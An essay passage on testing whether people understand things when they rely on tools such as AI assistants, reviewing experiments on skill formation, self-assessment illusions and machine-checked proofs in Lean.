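Directing a tool includes knowing why one input would be more informative than another. The navigator chooses landmarks in well-separated directions because, if two lines on the chart are almost parallel, a small error in either will move their crossing point a long way. The planner also chooses what to type, but she couldn't say why one question about a city would be more revealing than another.

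To question a result, the person has to be able to tell that it might be wrong and have some idea where the fault could be. If the chart shows deep water at the plotted position and the depth reading is shallow, the navigator knows that at least one of them is wrong. Keller and Bazerman report that experienced navigators develop a physical sense of the ship's motion that lets them feel when the readings or calculations contain an error. The man in the room has nothing like this, so he wouldn't notice if a misprint in the rulebook made him hand out nonsense.

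Repair here means fixing the reasoning, not the equipment. The navigator has to know what the gyrocompass contributed, so that when it fails she can see that the team needs the ship's heading from another source. She doesn't have to be able to mend the gyrocompass herself. A technician who could rebuild it but didn't know what a bearing was for would understand the instrument but not the navigation. The repair also can't come entirely from a checklist, since someone could add a page of instructions to the Chinese rulebook for when another page is missing, and following it wouldn't require understanding Chinese.

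She can use tools for any of this, and other people can usually do most of it for her. But she can't hand all three to a second program or a colleague and still be credited with understanding. Which steps she must be able to take still has to be settled for each subject, as it was for segregation.

The rule lets us credit a person with understanding part of what the system does. The sailor at the alidade can choose how to make his sighting, notice an implausible reading and retake it, so he understands how to take bearings. This doesn't show whether he understands how bearings are turned into a position. Similarly, a physicist on an experiment with a thousand members may understand her detector and take much of the rest on trust.

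Watching a system recover when something goes wrong doesn't show what each person in it understands. The *Palau*'s team recovered and found an efficient way of working without anybody having to see why it was efficient. An observer on the bridge would have learned that the team could repair its own procedure, but would have had to give the navigator the problem to find out whether she could have done so herself.

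## Test people with the tool and without it

So far we have only imagined how Tom would cope without his airflow program and how much he contributes when he uses it, but an examiner could measure both.

She would put the same what-if questions about the wing to Tom alone, to the program alone, and to Tom using the program. Some weeks later she would test Tom again without the program. This gives an unaided score, a tool-alone score, an aided score and a later unaided score. She should ask Tom how well he thinks he did only after collecting these scores, and record his answer separately.

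### Setting the test

The examiner has to decide what "without the tool" means. If she takes away Tom's pen as well as the program, she will mostly be testing his memory and mental arithmetic. It makes more sense to let him keep the tools for any step that she has decided a tool may take over, such as running the board in Schelling's model. The procedure then goes roughly like this:

1. Write what-if questions whose answers aren't in the program's manual or a textbook.
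2. Put them to Tom without the program. This has to come first, because afterwards he could repeat the program's answers.
3. Have somebody who knows nothing about wings paste the questions into the program word for word. Working out how to put a question to the program is part of what Tom contributes, so it shouldn't count towards the program's score.
4. Let Tom answer the questions with the program.
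5. Some weeks later, give Tom new questions of the same kind and difficulty, again without the program.

By step 4, Tom has already thought about the questions once, which may inflate his aided score slightly. An examiner with many people to test can avoid this by giving the program to only half of them.

The correct answers in the test also need to vary. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students made simulated diagnoses with AI advice and later without it. After every practice case, one group was told whether they and the AI were right, while another group received only the advice. On 30 of the later cases, the first group scored 56% and the second 48%. But the correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student could have done better on them just by saying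 "positive" more often. Over all 70 later cases, the two groups scored about the same.

It can be hard to get people to put the tool away. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. After a clearer warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, an examiner may record an aided score as an unaided one.

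### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the examiner asks 40 questions. Tom gets 10 right by himself, the program gets 30 right by itself, and together they get 32. The program therefore adds 22 to Tom's score (32 − 10), and Tom adds 2 to the program's (32 − 30). Six weeks later, Tom gets 16 right without the program, so he seems to have learned enough to answer 6 more questions by himself (16 − 10).

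The 10 questions Tom can answer without the tool bear on the verdict that he understands only the part he holds in his head, and it helps to know which 10 they are. If he can answer the questions about pressure but none about the shape of the wing, that verdict describes him almost exactly.

The gap of 22 measures how much Tom depends on the program. It doesn't prove that he lacks understanding, because the pupil who does long multiplication on paper would have a larger gap. The scores below are for Tom, the pupil and Barbara, who is using Tom's program. All the scores are invented.

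| Person and tool | Unaided | Tool alone | Aided | Unaided later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom with the program | 10 | 30 | 32 | 16 |
| Barbara with the program | 29 | 30 | 37 | 30 |
| The pupil with paper, on 40 multiplications | 2 | 0 | 36 | 3 |

The pupil scores 36 with her paper and 2 without it, a gain of 34. But the paper can't produce answers by itself, so she deserves the credit for all 36. Someone who compared only her aided and unaided scores would conclude that she understands less than Tom does.

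The program got 30 of the 32 correct answers without Tom, who added 2. This matters to the claim that only Tom and the program together understand. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski credit understanding to a scientist and her model jointly because neither could make the inferences alone, and that reason can apply to only a few of the 32 answers.

The difference of 2 is also a net figure. Tom may have corrected five of the program's wrong answers and spoiled three of its right ones, so the examiner should compare the answers question by question. Five corrections would be some evidence that he can tell when the program is wrong. If the program's answers vary from one run to the next, a difference of 2 in 40 could easily be luck, which is one reason researchers test groups of people.

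Adding little to a program's results doesn't show that a person understands little, because even Barbara could add almost nothing to a program that was nearly always right. She differs from Tom mainly in how well she scores without the program.

The program's own score of 30 is relevant to the conclusion that nobody understands, because if the questions are really new, the program can't simply have matched them to stored sentences. The score doesn't settle whether the program understands anything, and even if the program does, Tom may not.

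The 6 is the best evidence that some understanding has become Tom's own, since he can now use it without the program. It doesn't show that the program was a good way to learn, because someone who spent the same hours with a textbook might have gone from 10 to 20.

### What people keep after using a tool

Experiments on AI help usually collect only some of these scores. Researchers typically give the tool to some people and not to others, then test everybody without it.

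Psychologists were studying what people remember after cognitive offloading before chatbots were common. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people in each. Offloading helped people do the task, but they then did worse on an unexpected memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test and had to offload anyway, so offloading doesn't have to weaken memory. People seem to remember less partly because they see no reason to remember. A surprise test therefore measures what they remember by default, which may be less than they could remember.

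Bastani and colleagues had some high-school mathematics classes practise with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version that gave more structured help, and some with neither. Everyone then took an exam without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by about 14 points and the tutor raised them by 36. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored about 5 points lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

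The 5-point drop is less certain than it looks. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data and pointed out that six of the 13 classrooms using the ordinary chatbot had teachers with no class in either of the other groups, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. They also noted that the study had only 44 classrooms. With statistical methods suited to so few, the drop could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11).

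The tutor result is more secure. Students did far better while they had the tutor, but minutes later, on similar problems, they had no detectable advantage over students who had never had it. They may still have learned something, because the other students had been practising too, but we can infer almost nothing about how much they learned from the 36 points.

In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They all knew Python but had never used Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that asked them to find errors in code, say what a piece of code did, and explain the ideas behind the library.

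The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test. The paper reports this as 17%, though it is closer to 15%. InfoQ (2026) reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both programs and four people in the other group didn't.

The largest gap was in finding errors. The people without AI had made more errors while programming and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The gap matters for judging understanding because being able to tell when something is wrong is part of what separates the navigator from the man in the Chinese room.

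That quiz tested what people had learned about a library, whereas *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand what they have just made. In the study, 54 computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols per turn. Some students had a coding agent, an AI system that edits the user's files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. None of the students knew that they would be asked questions afterwards.

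Students who used the agent finished faster and built more accurate websites, but they understood their own code less well. The gap in their answers was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Beginners with the agent handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less than the experts did, so a teacher who marked only the websites couldn't have told the two groups apart.

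However, while agent users did worse at recognising what was in their code and saying what a piece of it was for, they did no worse at saying how the website would change if that piece changed. These what-if questions matter most under the definition of understanding used here. The exception may not mean much, because each student answered at most three such questions and could work out the answers from the code in front of them. But the agent may have harmed students' memory of the code more than their ability to reason about it.

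Balepur and colleagues then asked all the students to add features, such as a reset button, to their websites. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they started with better websites. Once the analysis adjusted for this, they did worse. All the students could use the chatbot during this task, so it tested how well they worked without the agent, but not without any AI.

Oertel and colleagues instead tested how well people could find faults in code. Their 35 participants ranged from students to professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them without help.

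| | Self-written code | Code produced with the chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Each piece of their own code had four faults, so the difference between 88.5% and 80% is about one more missed fault for every three people. Using the chatbot had also saved them about ten minutes of programming, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. For tasks this small, the time saved seems worth the extra missed faults, unless one of them has serious consequences. People also did much better on chatbot code than on code they had never seen, so they had learned something from writing prompts and checking the results.

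The test may partly measure memory. Participants said that remembering the original code was how they found 59% of the faults they caught in their self-written code, and 34% of those they caught in the chatbot code. Someone can remember that a line used to contain a plus sign without knowing why. But a person who understands a line well will probably remember it better, so removing memory from the test altogether would be hard.

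### Studies that found no loss, and how people used the tool

Not every study finds a loss. Oertel and colleagues report that Alakmeh and colleagues tested 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension whether they programmed with AI or without it. An experiment that small could easily miss a difference like the one Shen and Tamkin found. But Alakmeh and colleagues noticed that people who let the AI lead did well only while they had it, and struggled with comprehension and new tasks. In another small study, Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people a coding assistant to work on an existing program. The assistant helped them complete the tasks but didn't improve their comprehension of the program, and those who frequently checked its work tended to understand more.

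The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an essay-writing experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. In another experiment it describes, Contractor and Reyes supervised 211 people, and those who could use an AI assistant while studying did better on a later test without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of it remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while people who had asked it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

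The review reports the opposite overall result, from trials with 1,222 people in total. AI help improved people's work while they had it, but when they later worked without it, they did 0.42 standard deviations worse than people who had gone without. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The results therefore conflict on whether AI help is harmful on average, but in both cases people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than people who asked for finished work.

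Shen and Tamkin found something similar when they watched their recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
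| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The two people with the highest average let the assistant write their code, as did the people averaging 39%. Their programs would have looked much the same, and only the follow-up questions distinguished the two groups. The people with the lowest average wrote some code themselves. They sent the assistant more queries than most, but used it to fix errors without finding out what caused them.

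These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks why a piece of code works may be more curious or more able to begin with, and might have scored well anyway. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86, but people who find puzzles hard are probably more likely to ask for help. To learn whether asking for explanations makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for either explanations or solutions.

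Oertel and colleagues measured reliance more directly, by calculating how much of each person's final code came from the chatbot and how much of each prompt was copied from the task description. People who scored high on both measures took much longer to find each fault, though this too is only a correlation. One participant described the attitude as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

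Even so, the pattern fits the accounts of understanding. A person who asks for a finished answer gets a true sentence to accept, as Tom did from Barbara. A person who asks why the answer is right, and tries to follow the reply, practises making the connections that an examiner would later ask about. Two people can therefore score the same with the same tool but retain very different amounts without it.

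### A missing tool or a changed person

When Tom switches off the program, his score falls from 32 to 16. It would be wrong to say that the program has damaged him, since 16 is more than he could do before he had it. He has just lost a useful tool. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that a drop like this can't show by itself that using a tool has changed someone for the worse. For that, one needs to compare people with different histories:

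lasting effect of the tool = later unaided score after using it − later unaided score after the alternative

The alternative might be a textbook, a different AI system, or practice alone. If people like Tom who used a textbook now score 12, the program has left him 4 points better off than the textbook would have. If they score 20, it has left him 4 points worse off, even though he has improved. He would have lost skill in the ordinary sense only if his score had fallen below the 10 he started with by more than it would have through forgetting alone.

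Most of the results so far concern people learning less rather than losing skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin, for example, studied programmers who had never used Trio and so had no skill with it to lose.

The comparison group has to stay in the picture at every retest, because its members change too. Corbett and Tangen tested 375 people who believed some common misconception about psychology. Some talked to an AI system that argued against their misconception, and others had a neutral conversation with one. Immediately afterwards, the first group's belief was about 37 points lower on a 100-point scale. Two months later the difference had shrunk by about 16 points, which looks as if the effect was wearing off. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues separated the two groups, they found that the people who had heard the arguments had drifted back by only 6 points. The other 10 came from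 the comparison group, whose belief had weakened although nobody had argued with them. (Some people dropped out before the two-month test, so the split is approximate.)

It is harder to show that experienced people lose a skill, because researchers need to know how good they were before. In the best-known recent example, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that after doctors had routinely used AI during colonoscopies, they found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without it than they had before. This fits the worry that people look less carefully once they have a machine to look for them.

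The study was observational, however, so nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Other things may have changed meanwhile, such as which patients the doctors saw without AI, how busy the clinics were, or how tired the staff were. A comparison with similar doctors who had never used AI would help to rule these out, and another test after some months without AI would show whether the skill comes back. The study also measured only how often doctors detected adenomas, and a doctor could miss more of them and still understand how they develop and why they matter.

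Using a tool can change a person without lowering her overall score. Vicente and colleagues had 86 medical students practise simulated diagnoses, some of them with an AI system that was usually right but always wrong about one kind of difficult case. Afterwards everyone worked alone. The students who had used the AI were wrong on 26% of the difficult cases, compared with 1% for the others. On cases where the AI had been right, they made almost no errors, while the others made errors on about 2%. They had apparently learned the AI's rule, including its mistake, but an examiner who tested them only on the easier cases would have concluded that the AI had taught them well.

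This is a good reason to record which questions Tom gets wrong later. If he makes new mistakes that the program also makes, he has learned something false from it.

### Is it fair to take the tool away?

Defenders of the extended mind can object to measuring understanding with an unaided score. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then taking it away and asking him for the museum's address is like numbing part of Inga's brain and asking her. She would fail, but nobody would conclude that she hadn't known the address. On this view, only the aided score measures what a person understands, because taking away the tool impairs the mind being tested.

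The objection is partly right, because a low unaided score doesn't show that someone lacks understanding when she has her tool, as the pupil's 2 out of 40 makes clear. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who put great weight on testing people without AI, also deny that unaided performance is superior in itself.

Testing people with and without the tool is still worthwhile, because it measures how much they depend on it. Similarly, when a patient loses the use of part of her brain, doctors test what she can still do before they let her drive. Nobody takes these tests to mean that the lost part was unimportant.

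Dependence matters whenever the tool can fail, and external tools fail in more ways than brains do. A chatbot company can have an outage, change the model or raise the price. Confidentiality rules may also stop people from using the chatbot for some work. The *Palau* lost its gyrocompass while entering a harbour, when it was especially risky not to know who could manage without it.

The objection also doesn't apply to the tool-alone score, because pasting questions into the program takes nothing away from Tom. A defender of the extended mind who says that the program is part of him still has to explain why this part can answer 30 of the 40 questions without the rest of him. Otto's notebook and the pupil's paper can't answer anything on their own. So even if we accept that a tool can be part of a person's mind, we can still measure how much the rest of the person contributes by comparing the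 aided and tool-alone scores.

The acceptable amount of dependence varies with the task. If Tom only wants to satisfy his curiosity at the airport, he loses little by needing the program, because he can wait if it stops working. If he has to approve changes to the wing, he needs to cope both when the program is missing and when it is wrong. Switching it off tests only whether he can cope without it. To test whether he can cope with its errors, the examiner could plant a fault in the program, give it back without telling him, and see whether he still reads out its answers.

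## Check how well people judge their own understanding

An examiner could ask Tom whether he understands how wings work. This would take less time than writing 40 questions or planting faults in a program, and Tom knows things about his own mind that she doesn't. But people tend to overrate how well they understand things, and having a tool at hand seems to make them do it more.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

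Most people would say that they know how a zip works. Many of them get stuck when somebody asks how the slider joins the teeth. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil turned this into an experiment in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
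3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, saying how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of how something works lower after trying to explain it than before, an effect now called the illusion of explanatory depth. They overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be because someone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether she can, while someone who pictures a zip can easily mistake the picture for an explanation. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children.

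The second rating is also only an opinion, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how wrong the first one was. People may also have been rating something else at first. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a person who gives herself a six for the can opener may be rating how well she can open cans, and she may be right. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it. Tom could be confused in the same way and say "I understand it" because he knows how to get answers from the program.

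People in this experiment overrated their own understanding without using a tool. But *Too humble for words* suggests that the illusion may still come from outside knowledge, because people are vaguely aware that experts understand zips and mistake that understanding for their own.

### Feeling that one understands because others do

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Rabb described invented natural phenomena to people, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. They said either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists didn't understand it yet. Nobody received an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon.

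The first of the four experiments had 69 participants. According to Brown University (2016), the effect was small but consistent, and the ratings were low overall. So people mostly noticed that they didn't understand helium rain, but they noticed it a little less when somebody else understood it.

Participants might have reasoned that a phenomenon scientists have explained is probably fairly easy to understand. Sloman and Rabb's second experiment counts against this. When people heard that the explanation existed but was secret, their ratings of their own understanding didn't rise, although a secret explanation is equally good evidence that the phenomenon can be explained. The ratings seem to have depended on whether people could have obtained the explanation.

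Fullerton, Sloman and Chan repeated the test in China, in case people in a more collectivist society judged themselves differently, and found the same effect (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*). *Too humble for words* also describes a study by Zeveney and Marsh in which people rated their understanding of psychiatric disorders higher when they believed society understood the disorders.

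### Searching the internet

If hearing about an explanation can raise people's ratings of their own understanding, finding one online in seconds might raise them further. Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine experiments on this in 2015. In the basic design, one group looked up explanations of everyday things online and another group didn't use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, although they hadn't looked up any of those topics. They also thought that pictures of more active brains matched their own.

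*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Pictures on the web pages didn't account for the difference. In the last experiment, people who saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations were as confident as people who had searched.

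This suggests that at least part of the effect may come from familiarity. A glance at the preview makes the page seem familiar when it opens, and the reader takes that as a sign that she already knew what it told her. This explanation doesn't require her to be confused about where her mind ends.

Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, gives stronger evidence that people lose track of where an answer came from. The abstract, which MindBlog (2021) reprints, reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Some answered general knowledge questions with Google and others relied on memory. Those who used Google were afterwards more confident in their own ability to think and remember, and predicted they would know more in future without the internet's help.

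One of Ward's experiments suggests why. The psychology news site PsyPost, in *people attribute information they found online to their own memory*, describes how he made some people wait 25 seconds for Google's results. These people were no more confident than people who hadn't used Google at all, and they didn't expect to do better on a later test. They still got their information from Google, so having the information can't be what raises confidence. Google normally answers before a person has had time to search her memory and find nothing there, and the delay gave people that time. (It may also have annoyed them, which wouldn't have helped their confidence.)

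Ward asked people about facts, but not about how those facts are connected. The experiments on explanation come closer to testing understanding, but they measured how well people thought they could explain things. You can't tell from a rating alone how much a particular person has overrated herself.

### Illusions of understanding with AI

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied this worry to AI in 2024. They argued that scientists who rely on AI tools may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. Scientists may also think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools, or assume that a tool has no point of view. Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists would produce more while understanding less. They described this as a risk and didn't measure how often it happens.

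Scientists could misjudge their own understanding before they had AI. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued from Keil's experiments that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists overrate their understanding too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. They may also think a source knows more than it does, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The essay predicts that these illusions will grow as access becomes easier.

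In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) asks whether scientists must always suffer from such illusions, since every scientific explanation is incomplete. It seems they needn't. The illusion is not knowing what is missing, so a physicist who knows that her account of lift leaves out turbulence has an incomplete understanding but no illusion about it. Heck recommends preregistration, in which scientists write down their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, because it makes gaps in an explanation easier to notice.

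Findings about search engines may not apply to chatbots. A chatbot usually answers immediately and fluently, which on Ward's account should make it easy for people to mistake its answer for their own knowledge. But it often shows no list of results, and in Eliseev and Marsh's last experiment the list alone raised confidence. People may also find it harder to forget that something else answered when the reply is addressed to them. Still, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) note in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that a belief can depend on an AI system's output even if the person feels they formed it themselves.

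In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) describes a pattern that began with his own thesis. After hours of questioning AI systems, he had a vivid sense of having researched a subject but couldn't explain it on his own. He proposes to measure this gap as perceived knowledge minus actual knowledge, and expects it to widen when people read fluent answers without putting anything in their own words. The gap could also narrow, because an answer may mention a theory or an exception that is new to users and so show them how little they know. Adhikari acknowledges that he has collected no data.

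He does cite earlier research in which people did better with AI and still overestimated their performance. This mistake differs from the one in Ward's experiments. If Tom scores 32 with the program and thinks he scored 36, he has misjudged what he and the program did together, but he might still know that he would get only 10 without it.

### Misjudging speed

Two papers from 2026 measured how well people judge the benefits of AI, but only for time and effort. The larger one, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people and 24 simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them alone or with a chatbot.

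| | Average predicted time | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |

People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks it made them ten seconds slower, partly because they had to write a prompt. People also used AI more than predicted, on 47% of tasks instead of 33%. Their judgment didn't improve with experience during the session. Those who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were more likely to believe it was faster.

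The other paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found much the same with 1,237 participants. People predicted their unaided times accurately but underestimated their times with AI by almost a minute. The tasks felt easier with AI, which may be why people expected to finish them faster. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%, although they had expected it to speed them up.

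The two papers show that people can use AI, misjudge what it does for them, and go on misjudging it. They don't show that people misjudge what they understand, because the time a task takes doesn't measure understanding. Someone may take ten seconds longer with a chatbot because she stopped to think about its answer, and understand the matter better for it, while someone else may save an hour and learn nothing. People's accurate forecasts of how long they would take unaided also aren't evidence that they can judge their unaided understanding, since a person can know how long it takes to write a sentence about wings without knowing whether the sentence is right.

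### Measuring the overestimate

A rating such as "six out of seven" can't be subtracted from a test score, which is a practical problem with Adhikari's formula. The examiner can avoid it by asking Tom to predict his score:

overestimate = expected unaided score − actual unaided score

If Tom expects to answer 24 of the 40 questions without the program and answers 10, he overrates himself by 14 questions. If he expected 8, the difference would be −2, meaning he slightly underrated himself.

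Tom has to make this prediction before the test. The examiner already plans to ask him afterwards how well he thinks he did, which is useful, but by then struggling with 40 questions would have lowered his opinion of his own understanding, as writing explanations did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Ward's second experiment, which PsyPost also describes, is a good model. After a first quiz, people predicted how they would do on a second one without Google.

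The examiner could proceed like this:

1. Tell Tom exactly what he will have. He may use pen and paper, but the program will be off.
2. Show him two or three what-if questions of the kind he will face, which aren't in the test, so that he doesn't predict how well he could recite Bernoulli's principle.
3. Ask how many of the 40 he will get right, and have him write the number down.
4. Ask how many he would get right with the program.
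5. Give him the unaided test, and subtract.

The question about the program helps her interpret the other answer. If Tom expects 24 without the program and 34 with it, he knows it helps him but has still overrated himself. If he expects 33 without it and 34 with it, he may have missed the words "without the program", and she should ask again.

She could also have Tom mark each question he expects to get right, just before he answers it. Someone who expects to get 10 right and does so has an overestimate of zero, but may have been wrong about which 10. Engineers who misjudged their understanding in this way would check the parts of a design they understand and approve the rest without checking. But marking the questions gives Tom a brief look at each one, so this method suits a second group of people better than a second round with Tom.

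The overestimate is separate from how much a person depends on a tool, as these invented scores show.

| Person | Expects without the tool | Gets without it | Overestimate | Gets with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 24 | 10 | 14 | 32 |
| Barbara | 27 | 29 | −2 | 37 |
| The pupil who multiplies on paper | 2 | 2 | 0 | 36 |

The pupil depends on her paper more than Tom depends on his program, but she knows she does, so she doesn't need to be warned against doing long multiplication in her head.

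The program doesn't account for all of the 14 by which Tom overrates himself, since people overrate themselves without any tool. Suppose people like Tom who have never had the program also score 10 on average, and expect 17. They overrate themselves by 7, which leaves 7 of Tom's 14 that the program might explain. Only randomly assigning people to use the program would show whether it does, because those who choose to download it may already think highly of their grasp of aeronautics.

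### When the tool is supposed to be part of the person

Defenders of the extended mind can reply that these people have made no mistake. If Google is part of someone's mind, she knows more when she has it, and when she says "I understand it", that may be true of her and Google together. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* reports that the philosopher Ludwig expects digital resources to bring "an explosion of dispositional beliefs and knowledge". Dispositional beliefs are those people hold even when they aren't thinking about them. Someone whose mind had grown in this way ought to rate it higher.

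The reply is somewhat persuasive for questions that don't mention the tool. If an examiner asks Tom only whether he understands lift, he may be answering for himself and the program together. The experiment with slowed results also fits the reply fairly well, because a tool that takes 25 seconds to return results is no longer easy to reach, so it meets one of Clark and Chalmers's conditions less well.

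It doesn't explain the studies that asked specifically about unaided ability. Ward's participants predicted their scores on a quiz without Google, and those who had used Google expected to do better than they had reason to. That prediction is wrong whether or not the mind extends into tools, because it is about performance without the tool. *Too humble for words* describes the same pattern in a review by Rabb and colleagues. People rated their ability to answer factual questions without the internet higher when the internet was accessible than when it wasn't.

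A defender might answer that people can't be expected to know how they would do with part of their mind missing, any more than Inga could with part of her brain numbed. That may well be true, but the predictions were still wrong, and this answer doesn't explain why they were too high and not just inaccurate.

The reply is weakest for Sloman and Rabb's experiments. Participants rated their own understanding of helium rain higher after hearing that some scientists understood it. The participants had just learned that the phenomenon existed, and they had never met these scientists, read their work or relied on them for anything. Counting the scientists' understanding as part of the participants' minds would also mean counting every phone number that directory assistance could give them.

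Even where the reply succeeds, it gives the examiner a reason to ask Tom a more exact question. Tom could truthfully say "I understand it when I have the program" and still be badly wrong if he said "I understand it." Otto takes his notebook everywhere because he knows how much he needs it. But someone who expects to score 24 without the program, and would actually score 10, may see no need to bring the laptop.

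## Machine-made proofs as a worked case

When Tom answers a question about wings, an examiner has to find out both whether he is right and whether he understands. The two are easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small theorem that makes a good example: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so their product isn't negative.

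Understanding this proof means grasping how the conclusion depends on the condition and on the factorisation. A true theorem couldn't have been false, but an examiner can still ask what-if questions by changing the condition or the expression. If x could go down to −2, the theorem would fail, because x + 1 could be negative. If the final 1 became a 2, the theorem would still hold, because every value would go up by 1. If it became a 0, the theorem would fail, because the original expression is already 0 at x = 1.

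### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. One of the best known is Lean, which relies on a correspondence between proofs and programs. A proof that A implies B works like a program that takes a proof of A as input and gives a proof of B as output, so Lean can check a proof by checking that a program fits together. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes the stages, which go roughly like this:

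1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem in Lean's language.
2. The same person or system types a series of commands, such as one that rewrites an expression or applies a known result. Many of the known results come from Mathlib, a library that hundreds of people have written.
3. Lean turns the commands into a single program, the proof term.
4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, checks the proof term against fixed logical rules.

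Suppose somebody claims that the expression in the small theorem equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The kernel won't accept any proof of that, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1.

The kernel is small so that people can inspect it. It could still contain a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in the others. A person who trusts the kernel can therefore know that the theorem is true, no matter how an AI system arrived at the proof or whether anyone can follow it. She is in the same position as Tom after he heard Barbara's explanation of lift, but with an even better source.

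### What people still have to judge

Lean can't check whether a theorem states what its author meant. If someone types the assumption x ≥ 1 instead of x ≥ −1, Lean will accept a proof of a weaker theorem. If they type two assumptions that no number meets, such as x ≥ −1 and x ≤ −2, they can prove anything about x, because no x can serve as a counterexample. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a real mistake of this sort in the mathematics of gases. A theorem referred to a class of functions that contained only the zero function, so it held trivially. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the problem.

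People also have to check the proofs for hidden assumptions. The same paper describes an audit in which reviewers rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had processed, because the rejected proofs used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result.

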